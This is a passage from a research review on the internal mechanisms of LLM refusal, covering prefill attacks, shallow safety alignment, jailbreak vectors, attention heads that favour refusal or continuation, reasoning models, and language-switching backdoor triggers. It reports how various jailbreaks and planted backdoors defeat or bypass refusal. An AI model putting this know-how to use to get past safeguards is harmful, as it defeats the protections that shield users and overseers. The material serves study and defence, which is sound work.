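To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues ran each chat model and its base model over the same harmful answers, which they had obtained from another, jailbroken model. At each token, they compared the two models' predictions for the next one. If P(w) is the chat model's probability for token w and Q(w) is the base model's, the KL divergence between them is

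KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

summed over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make the same prediction, and it grows as their predictions move apart.

In a hypothetical case of shallow alignment, an answer can open only by refusing or by agreeing, and safety training changes only the chance of each opening.

| | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a refusing opening | 10% | 98% |
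| Chance of refusal after a refusing opening | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of refusal after an agreeing opening | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of refusal | 14% | 97% |

The overall figure for the safety-trained model is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.97. At the opening, the KL divergence is

0.98 × log(0.98 / 0.10) + 0.02 × log(0.02 / 0.90) ≈ 2.16

and after the opening it is zero. The trained model looks very safe, but a prefill that forces an agreeing opening cuts its chance of refusing from 97% to 5%, the same as for the base model.

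The real models showed a similar but less extreme pattern, with much higher KL divergence over the first few tokens than later on. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. The same weakness helps explain why further training can undo safety so quickly. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the updates changed its predictions most at the opening tokens.

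### Why training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues blame the examples that models learn from. People who write example refusals for training don't begin them with harmful text. When a model instead learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon starts every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a further reason why most of the learning in refusal training happens at the opening of the answer. The usual training loss pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.9 when p is 0.1, but only 0.05 when p is 0.95. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens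 get a smaller push. Their proof assumes that the probabilities of these later tokens come close to one. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probabilities settled nearer 0.5, so the real effect must be weaker than the idealised one.

The same tendency to continue whatever has begun can also defeat a refusal later on. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model carry on. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B produced harmful text in over 75% of cases, even though the answer had started safely. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found something similar without any inserted text, in a coding model that had undergone further training on harmful examples. In one group of ten requests, nine answers opened with a refusal and then turned harmful. A refusing opening makes a refusal likely, then, but it doesn't commit the model to one. (Claude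 3.5 Haiku moved in the other direction when it began to refuse at a new sentence.)

Shallow alignment has persisted since 2024. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that prefilling still worked on all 50 open models tested, and that larger models were generally no more resistant. But training can also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of training suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, repeated the KL measurement and found that the divergence stayed high throughout the response. However, a high divergence shows only that training changed the model's predictions at that depth, not that the model would return to a refusal from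 there.

### Where a prefill breaks refusal

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), Alex Kwon examined what happens inside models when the start of their answer is prefilled. The main experiments used four chat models from the Qwen, SmolLM and Phi families, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Prefilling a short phrase of agreement cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and to between 0% and 5% in the other three. The effect was a little weaker in two larger models, where refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

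A harm probe applied at the end of the prompt, before the prefill, gave the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Kwon acknowledges that no prefill could have changed these scores. A weaker prefill was more informative because it produced both outcomes, with the model refusing 41 of 70 harmful requests and answering 29. The refused requests tended to have higher harm scores, but the score separated the two groups only modestly. The harm signal can therefore still influence the outcome when the prefill commits the model less firmly to answering.

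Kwon next tried to bring refusal back by adding a harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's layer 12 states over the prefill and the next 18 tokens. This restored refusal to 41%, and adding the direction over only the first half of that span restored it to 42%. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single token at the onset restored 9%. The tokens that decide whether the model refuses therefore span more than one position but come early in the answer.

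The "first half" includes the prefill. When Kwon left the prefill alone and changed only the tokens the model had generated, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases. The prefill's wording also mattered, since the same repair restored refusal to 86% after a one-word prefill but to at most 12% after a long one that promised detailed instructions.

Some of the repair may come from disturbing the model in any direction. In a closely related test, the harm direction restored refusal to 48%, while random directions of the same size averaged 14%, and at least one reached 60%. But many of the answers that didn't count as refusals after the repair were harmless evasions, so the refusal rate understates how much safer the model became.

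### Restoring refusal without refusing everything

A useful repair should not make the model refuse benign requests, but adding the harm direction often did. When Kwon added it at every position, including those in the request, the best setting made the model refuse 83% of harmful requests but also 40% of benign ones. Adding it only over the response was more selective, and the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of benign ones. Raising the strength by half increased these rates to 74% and 28%, and at double strength the text became incoherent. Changing the states over a benign request probably makes the request look harmful to the model, which would explain why the broader edit causes more refusals of benign requests.

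Another edit worked much better. Kwon averaged the model's states early in its answers, once with plain requests and once with the prefill, and added the difference between the averages to the model's states during prefilled answers. On new requests, refusal rose from almost nothing to 74%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Refusals of benign requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Kwon's general conclusion that monitoring works and steering fails is therefore too pessimistic about steering. It holds for the single harm direction but not for this fuller difference between refusing and complying. However, Kwon built and tested the vector with the same prefill, so it may not work against others.

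### Ordinary continuation or suppression?

To find out how the prefill continues to affect the answer, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the generated answer to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon instead removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, the refusal rate was 1%. Blocking attention to the prefill only in the later part of the answer had almost no effect.

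For comparison, Kwon tested the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety training to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave nearly the same result. Kwon concludes that the prefill works through ordinary continuation, in which the model keeps writing the kind of text already begun, rather than through a mechanism that specifically suppresses safety.

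This is good evidence that ordinary continuation is enough to sustain a harmful answer. It is weaker evidence that nothing else happens in the chat model, because blocking attention restored only 24% of refusals there. The only other route Kwon tested, through the early MLPs, also had an effect that the base model shared. Kwon did find one small difference that only safety training could explain. When blocking attention made compliant words less likely, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

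This is override, as defined earlier. The prefill cannot have weakened the refusal signal at the assistant-start tokens, which come before it, and removing some of the prefill's influence lets refusal partly return. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that information about harm also remains available far into a harmful answer. This information was hard to read at the generated tokens, but when the researchers inserted the assistant-start tokens again partway through the answer, the states there clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. Models may have learned to assess safety mainly at those tokens, which normally appear only once.

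### Continuation heads and safety heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the components that oppose each other in such an attack. They compared two prompts containing the same agreeable phrase. In one, the phrase was inside the user's message, and the models usually refused. In the other, it came just after the message, where it acts much like a prefill. They swapped the outputs of individual attention heads between the two runs to find the heads that mattered most, then switched off each of these heads during attacks. They called a head a safety head if attacks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often.

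In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack normally succeeded on 16% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4%, while multiplying that of three continuation heads by five raised it to 64%. Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by their effect on the same attack, so the direction of these changes is unsurprising, but their size shows that a few heads can change whether the attack succeeds. When they used random heads in a related steering method, the success rate hardly changed.

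This can be consistent with Kwon's finding that disabling any single head leaves refusal intact. Kwon disabled heads on plain requests, where the push towards refusal is much stronger than it needs to be. Under a jailbreak, the tendencies to refuse and to comply are more evenly matched, so a smaller change can decide the outcome. The two studies also used different models.

The term "safety head" covers heads that do two different jobs. Deng and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' reversed question, which requires the model to use a word of agreement to identify a request as harmful. With its safety heads switched off, Llama identified 52% of harmful requests as harmful, down from 89%, which suggests that these heads help recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching the safety heads off made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold reduced the share from 97% to 45%. That would make sense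 if Qwen's heads promote words of refusal whatever the question.

Deng and colleagues and Kwon agree that the model's tendency to continue outweighs its tendency to refuse. They differ on how actively safety training counteracts continuation. Deng and colleagues describe two sets of heads with opposing effects, whereas Kwon found mostly passive continuation with a small push towards refusal. Testing the continuation heads in a base model would help settle this, because heads that only continue text should already do so before safety training. Deng and colleagues studied only chat models and one type of attack. They also limited each answer to 32 tokens, so their results are mainly about how answers begin.

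### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their reply, so the reply may begin hundreds of tokens after the request. A model might recognise that the request is harmful, lean towards refusing while it reasons, and then answer anyway.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end it. These included small models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and switching off some of them reduced the rate of harmful answers to below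 10%.

This looks like suppression just before the answer, but the probe may have learned to detect harmful topics rather than refusal, because it was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones. The high score during reasoning would then mean that the model was still representing the harm, not that it was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar change in ordinary chat models, whose internal states reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal a few template tokens later. The result for the attention heads doesn't depend on whether the probe detects harm or refusal, although some of the improvement could come from answers too degraded to be harmful.

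Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found the drop at the start of the reasoning rather than the end. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring each model's states along refusal directions taken from the chat models. The distilled models' states partly matched those of the chat models while reading a harmful request, then dropped at the first token of reasoning. Adding the refusal direction at that token reduced the share of harmful answers from 49% to 15% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 7% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

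The intervention shows that the first token matters, but the drop in refusal there may not mean that the model has decided to comply. These models nearly always began their reasoning with a word such as "Okay", even when they later refused. A measure based on refusing words would fall at such a token whatever the model did next. By the researchers' own measure, the drop was also far smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model gave more harmful answers. The two studies examined some of the same models, so they probably disagree about where refusal falls because they measured different things.

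In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) avoided this problem by working mostly with the text. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. If the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began, the choice of chain would make no difference. In all four models they tested, answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete.

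Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. When it described someone asking the model about a crime, the model refused in all 15 continuations. When a nearly identical sentence treated the crime as something the model was trying to work out, it almost always complied. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. They suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function, though the two models also differ in size. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) likewise found that the model's state at the first reasoning token closely predicted the final decision, and that later reasoning had little influence.

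Written reasoning can also protect a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that the same distilled Llama model had refused, and steered the model away from refusing them. They varied whether it kept its original reasoning, had none, or wrote new reasoning under steering.

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Complied |
|---|---|---|
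| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

With its original reasoning in place, the model still refused many requests under steering. When the reasoning had been written under steering, the model complied in nearly half of cases even after the steering had stopped. The reasoning therefore affects the decision partly through its text, which the model reads as it writes the answer. The exact percentages need some caution because the model refused every request in this study's test set, whereas Yin and colleagues recorded harmful answers to 32% of requests from the same benchmark and *First Token Matters* recorded 45%. The studies must have counted refusals or generated answers differently.

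Sometimes a model reasons its way into complying with a harmful request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found this in models that had learned to reason from harmless material such as mathematics and code. As they reasoned, their internal states shifted towards compliance and represented the request as less harmful. A prefill, by contrast, leaves the model's original representation of the request's harmfulness unchanged. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested a range of reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that most frontier models seldom produced harmful reasoning, but when they did, the final answer tended to be harmful too.

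## Whether different attacks and models share one mechanism

Most of the evidence so far concerns one kind of attack at a time. Suffixes, personas, disguises and prefills may defeat refusal in different ways, or they may all cause the same change inside the model. If they share a mechanism, a fix for it should also work against future attacks.

### Vectors that carry over between attacks

The main evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, in which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven open chat models. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector. They took the model's state at the last token of the instruction with the jailbreak, subtracted its state for the same request asked plainly, and averaged the differences over 282 requests. They then collected successful attacks, usually 20 of each type, and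 subtracted one type's vector from the model's state at every token.

Subtracting a vector derived from one type of attack also worked against other types, which would be unexpected if each type worked in its own way. In Vicuna-13B, even the vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes stopped all 260 attacks of 13 types. In the four models that were easier to jailbreak, the success rate fell from 100% to below 14% whichever vector the researchers used, while a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. The three better-defended Llama models gave similar results on fewer types of attack. Adding the vectors caused jailbreaks much more effectively than adding a random vector did.

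The vectors also point in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four easier models. A vector for translating harmful requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, was much less similar to the rest.

This kind of transfer can happen even if two attacks work quite differently. Suppose that three numbers describe a model's state: the strength of its refusal signal, a trait that only attack A produces, and a trait that only attack B produces. A plain harmful request gives (4, 0, 0), attack A gives (1, 3, 0) and attack B gives (1, 0, 3). The jailbreak vectors are then

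A: (−3, 3, 0)

B: (−3, 0, 3)

and their cosine similarity is 9/18, or 0.5. Subtracting A's vector from B's state gives

(1, 0, 3) − (−3, 3, 0) = (4, −3, 3)

The refusal signal returns to 4, whatever lowered it in each case. Any jailbreak that often turns refusals into answers may produce a vector that contains some loss of refusal. So the transfer is good evidence that the attacks leave the model in a similar state by the end of the prompt, but weaker evidence that they reach that state in the same way. The states also have parts specific to each attack. In an earlier version of the paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that the differences between the model's states on jailbreak and plain prompts clustered by type of jailbreak.

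### Do the attacks hide the harm?

Ball and colleagues suggest that the attacks all reduce how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. They computed a harmfulness vector by subtracting the model's average internal state for harmless questions from its average for harmful ones. In most of the models, the state at the end of the instruction was less similar to this vector for successful jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests, though the difference was much less clear in MPT-7B.

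However, the 2024 version specifies that the "last instruction token" is the tag that closes the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues found that a reading taken even one token after the request can mix harm with refusal. Adding Ball and colleagues' vector to harmless questions also made the models refuse them, so the vector may be closer to a refusal direction than to a harmfulness direction. When Ball and colleagues instead built the vector from all the instruction's tokens, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT-7B. This would make sense if the attacks weaken refusal more than the representation of harm.

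To find out how much of the transfer depends on this vector, Ball and colleagues removed its direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the steering. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded in three of the models.

| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
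| MPT-7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Most of the vectors' advantage over a random vector came from the harmfulness direction in Vicuna and Llama, but almost none of it did in MPT. Removing the direction also barely reduced the similarity between the jailbreak vectors, whereas removing the refusal component in the toy example would leave the vectors with nothing in common. So the real vectors share something else as well. One possibility is that many jailbreaks add a lot of instructions to a short question, and the vectors partly reflect that. Testing harmless requests inside the same wrappers, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for role-play, would help show how much of the similarity comes from the added text.

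The size of the drop in the harmfulness reading did not predict which attacks worked best. Requests for poems lowered it more than almost any other jailbreak, but they succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time in the four easier models. An "evil confidant" persona lowered it less in Qwen1.5-14B and succeeded 96% of the time. Steering stopped nearly every attack on Qwen, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 percentage points, so the vectors must have disturbed much more than its willingness to answer harmful requests.

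### A refusal signal and an affirmation signal

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) looked for a common pattern in individual attention heads across seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. It calculated how much each head's output favoured a refusing word such as "Sorry" over an agreeing one such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, a head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and a head in layer 26 contributed most to agreement.

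They scaled the readings so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head scores 1 on harmless ones. The table gives some of the results for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 that other developers trained further.

| Prompt | Affirmation head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
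| GCG (suffix search) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PAIR (rewriting by a second model) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| DeepInception (demonstration-based) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| ReNeLLM (rule-based) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (rule-based) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (evolutionary search) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The attacks He et al. tested all shift the balance between the refusal head and the affirmation head, but some do so almost entirely through one of them. In Llama-2-7B, GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, while GPTFuzz and AutoDAN hardly changed the affirmation head. The attacks therefore vary more than the paper suggests when it concludes that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and enhances the affirmation signal.

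The GCG result looks like override, since the refusal signal is present alongside a strong push towards agreement. In Arditi and colleagues' test on Qwen 1.8B, however, the refusal signal fell sharply. The two models may differ, or the difference may come from the measurements. Arditi and colleagues measured the whole residual stream along the refusal direction, while He and colleagues followed a single head in Llama-2-7B. Other heads in that model could have contributed much less under the attack without affecting that measurement.

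The PAIR result agrees with *HARC*, which also found an active refusal signal in a Llama model. However, a high reading before the answer doesn't always mean that something overrode refusal at the first word. In He and colleagues' example of a PAIR prompt, refusing words remained the most likely continuation through the last layer, so the answer probably began with a refusal. They describe other attacks in which the model refused at first and then complied. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few tokens of the answer and then faded. The refusal mechanism worked at the start, but the model didn't keep refusing, so the failure was at the last link of the chain.

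The study also reports that jailbreaks deceive the model's "harmfulness perception", which it measured with probes at the last token of the prompt. Two of the three kinds of probe found directions that correspond to words such as "Sure" and "cannot", so they probably measured something closer to refusal than to harm. The probe readings correlated with the shift in the two heads at 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. But He and colleagues had ranked the heads by words they chose using the probes' directions, so some correlation was likely, and it doesn't show that the attacks hide the harm.

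### Probes that fail on new attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks do not all share one mechanism. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the model's state at the last token of the prompt.

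The best probes were right at least 70% of the time in every model, and over 80% in three of them, on new examples of attacks they had seen in training. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was 41% to 64% in four of the models, depending on the model and the type of probe, while guessing would give about 50%. The exception was Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training and where average accuracy was 74% to 79%.

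This may not conflict with the finding by Ball and colleagues that their vectors worked on nearly every type of attack. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain requests, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A fall in the refusal signal could be common to all jailbreaks and still predict poorly which of them succeed. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play removed much of the contrast between harmful and benign requests even when the model went on to refuse.

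A probe trained on one attack can also lose accuracy on another when both attacks depend on the same signal but succeed at different levels of it. Suppose attack A gives refusal readings between 2 and 4 and succeeds below 3, while attack B gives readings between 5 and 7 and succeeds below 6. A probe that learned the threshold of 3 from attack A would predict that attack B always fails. It would be wrong whenever attack B's reading is below 6, even though a weaker refusal signal makes both attacks more likely to succeed.

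Attacks may also differ in why they fail. Kirch and colleagues used an automatic grader that counts vague or incoherent answers as failures, so one attack may fail mostly because the model refuses, and another because the model can't make sense of the prompt. A probe trained on the first kind of failure would not be expected to detect the second. They acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect, so their result shows a limit of simple detectors more than it proves that the mechanisms are separate.

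They also argue that the relevant features are non-linear, meaning that no single direction captures them. To test this, they used the probes to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing the models' states along a linear probe's direction raised average compliance from 21% to 28%, while using a small neural network as the probe raised it to 41%. Pushing the other way reduced compliance to 15% with the linear probe and 5% with the network.

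The network clearly gave better control, but some of its advantage could come from the more flexible procedure used with it. The linear method added the same vector to every state, whereas the network-guided method recalculated the change for each state over several steps. Linear edits can also be far more powerful than this one, since Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by ablating a single direction. The experiment therefore shows that one linear probe for jailbreak success steers poorly, but not that refusal or its failure is non-linear.

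### The same training, different weak points

Even if two attacks work through the same mechanism in one model, another model might resist one of them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much a model's resistance to different attacks depends on chance. They took one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in random seed. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models.

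The researchers sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each model 20 times and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal. After a correction for sampling noise, these rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run. The correlation was 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered it slightly further, to 0.779.

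The title slightly exaggerates the difference, since a correlation of 0.811 is still high and separately trained models tend to be vulnerable to the same prompts. But the most effective attack often differs between them. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

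Some of the differences come from particular combinations of template and request. Chang and colleagues took the prompts that combine the 91 templates with a set of 300 requests, then subtracted each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty. After this subtraction, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So a model's weak points include pairings that can't be predicted from the template or the request alone. This gives some support to the argument in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) for causes specific to individual prompts, though Chang and colleagues measured behaviour and did not trace the cause of any jailbreak.

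The automatic judge often labelled refusals as compliance, and correcting for this lowered the average rate of non-refusal from 53% to 28%. In a set of 1,200 hand-labelled answers from four models, the correlation was still 0.156 higher between models from the same run, but with a wide 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294.

An appendix to the same study suggests that models with different weak points can still refuse in much the same way. Chang and colleagues ablated each model's own refusal direction in 12 of the models, which raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. They then tried directions from other pretraining runs. Because two runs can store the same information along different axes, they first calculated a rotation that aligned one model's activations with the other's. In one model, ablating a direction from another run had 3% of the effect of ablating the model's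 own direction without the rotation, and 79% with it. The rotated direction had at least half the effect of the model's own in 11 of the 12 models.

These models therefore seem to share a refusal mechanism, up to a change of axes, but differ in which prompts defeat it. The ablation used plain requests, so it doesn't show whether a given jailbreak acts on that mechanism the same way in each model. For five of the models, the researchers had to relax a standard limit on how much the ablation may change the output for harmless prompts.

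### Rerouting or suppression?

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of suppression with its alternatives in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They built attribution graphs in Llama-2-7B-Chat for 30 pairs of prompts, each with a benign request and an attack, and conclude that successful attacks route computation around safety features instead of suppressing them.

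Their measure of rerouting looks at paths through the graph. The strength A of a path is the product of the weights of its connections, and its rerouting score is

|A(attack) − A(benign)| / A(benign)

They averaged this over the 20 strongest paths in the benign graph. They measured "safety suppression" as the number of features that lost more than half their activity between the benign prompt and the attack. Rerouting correlated with the attack's success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010), while suppression did not (r = −0.127, p = 0.503).

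Neither measure tests the conclusion very well. Suppose a path has two connections with weights 0.5 and 0.4, so its strength is 0.2. If the attack reduces the second weight to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05 and the rerouting score is 0.75. The path has weakened but nothing has taken a different route, so a high score is compatible with suppression.

A more basic problem with the suppression count is that the baseline prompts were benign. A request for a cake recipe gives the model no reason to refuse, so an attack has little refusal to suppress. The count also includes features of every kind. In one failed attack that began with the cake request, Wagle and colleagues attribute the lost features to recipes, not safety. Comparing each attack with the same harmful request asked plainly would have avoided this.

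The graphs also leave out the parts of the model where other studies found the refusal signal. The main analysis covers the first six of 32 layers, but He and colleagues found the same model's strongest refusal head in layer 21. The graphs connect features only at the same token position, so they can't show attention heads carrying information from the request to the assistant-start tokens, a step that adversarial suffixes seem to interfere with.

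Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, and all four moved from a harmless topic to a harmful question. The prompts that used well-known personas or told the model to ignore its instructions all failed, so the correlation depends on very few cases of one kind of attack. When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to the first 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the new rerouting scores had almost no relation to the old ones. They attribute this to poor reconstruction of the model's activity in the middle layers. But reconstruction was also poor within the original six layers, where they found that it explained only 21% of the variation at layer 3 and 44% at layer 5.

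A larger test with 500 further pairs provides no evidence about jailbreaks. The prompts in each pair were on unrelated topics, so their graphs had almost no features in common, and the rerouting score was exactly zero every time. Wagle and colleagues rightly attribute this to a limit of the measure.

They also tried to stop the four successful attacks by switching off the three features that each attack had activated most strongly. The model did not refuse in any case. This is some evidence that those features weren't essential to the attacks, but it doesn't test whether the attacks suppressed refusal, which would require restoring a signal that the attack had removed.

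### Differences that don't come from the method

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons between studies because the measure, token position and baseline stay the same. Such comparisons show that some of the variation between attacks is real. In He and colleagues' measurements of Llama-2-7B, the same refusal head was at full strength under GCG but at a tenth of that under DeepInception, although a single head can't represent the whole refusal signal.

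Results also differ between models. GPTFuzz lowered the refusal head to 0.28 in Llama-2-7B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B, a closely related model. *HARC* found a similar split between Llama and Qwen for DAN. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction accounted for most of the transfer between attacks in Llama-2-13B but very little in MPT-7B.

The same fix can work against attacks that have different mechanisms, because steering a model strongly enough towards refusal can make it refuse however the attack worked. This could be good enough for a defender, provided that the steering doesn't also make the model refuse harmless requests or damage its other abilities, as Ball and colleagues' steering did in Qwen.

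These studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, several of them from 2023, and none examined a current production model. The closest evidence is still Lindsey and colleagues' analysis of one jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is two years old. Larger models with newer safety training may fail in other ways, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest caution in generalizing even between closely related models.

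## What backdoor triggers do inside a model

A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can interfere with mechanisms they already contain but can't add new ones. Someone who plants a backdoor changes the weights, by slipping examples into the training data or by editing the finished model.

Training could make that change by building a new pathway that leads from the trigger to the unwanted behaviour and is otherwise inactive, or by connecting the trigger to a mechanism the model already has. A separate pathway might show up as unusual activity, and a developer could perhaps remove it without damaging anything else. If the trigger uses an existing mechanism, the activity it causes may look normal, and removing that mechanism may damage ordinary abilities too.

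A backdoor that stops refusals could work by suppression, non-engagement or override. The right comparison is between the same request with and without the trigger, in the same backdoored model. A comparison with a clean model would also reflect everything else the extra training changed.

### Triggers that switch the language

The most detailed evidence comes from harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted triggers in the pretraining data. When a certain three-word Latin sequence follows an English text, the model continues in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. These backdoors can be studied without training a model to do harm, and software can detect the change of language.

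In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model once with the real trigger and once with fake Latin words with the same number of tokens. They then copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much more likely the next French or German word became. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 2 to 8 in a 32-layer model.

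The team next looked for the attention heads that matter most. The "trigger heads" were the ten whose outputs did most to bring about the switch when copied from the real run. To find the "language heads", the researchers left out the trigger and compared a context already in French or German with an English one. They measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index:

J = (number of heads in both sets) / (number of heads in either set)

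If two sets of ten have three heads in common, there are 17 different heads in all and J is 3/17, or 0.18. With six in common, J is 6/14, or 0.43. These are the lowest and highest values that Lasnier and colleagues found, whereas two random sets would average below 0.01. They conclude that the triggers hijack the model's existing language machinery. (This is a different use of the word from the attention hijacking by adversarial suffixes.)

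Some of this overlap is expected, because both tests score a head by how much it raises the probability of a French or German word, so a head that helps write French near the output will do well in both. The three shared heads that stood out for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, close to the end. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the trigger ultimately acts through the model's ordinary language components, but it provides little evidence about how the signal reaches them.

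The causal evidence is also stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German continuations, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these two models were trained on so much French that it became a default.

### A signal that language probes miss

Three months later, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer.

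In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one, where the model will predict the next word. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The trigger's three words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and 70% of the time when completely reversed. Scrambling the nine tokens across the words nearly destroyed the effect. The heads seem to assemble each word and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order.

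Kulumba and colleagues found almost no component from layer 8 to layer 30 that added to the signal, but the signal must still have been present in those layers. Replacing the state at the last position with one from a run in which common English words stood in for the trigger removed about 95% of the shift towards French at each layer they checked this way. So the switch to French, like refusal, doesn't depend on any single head, though it does depend on the last position.

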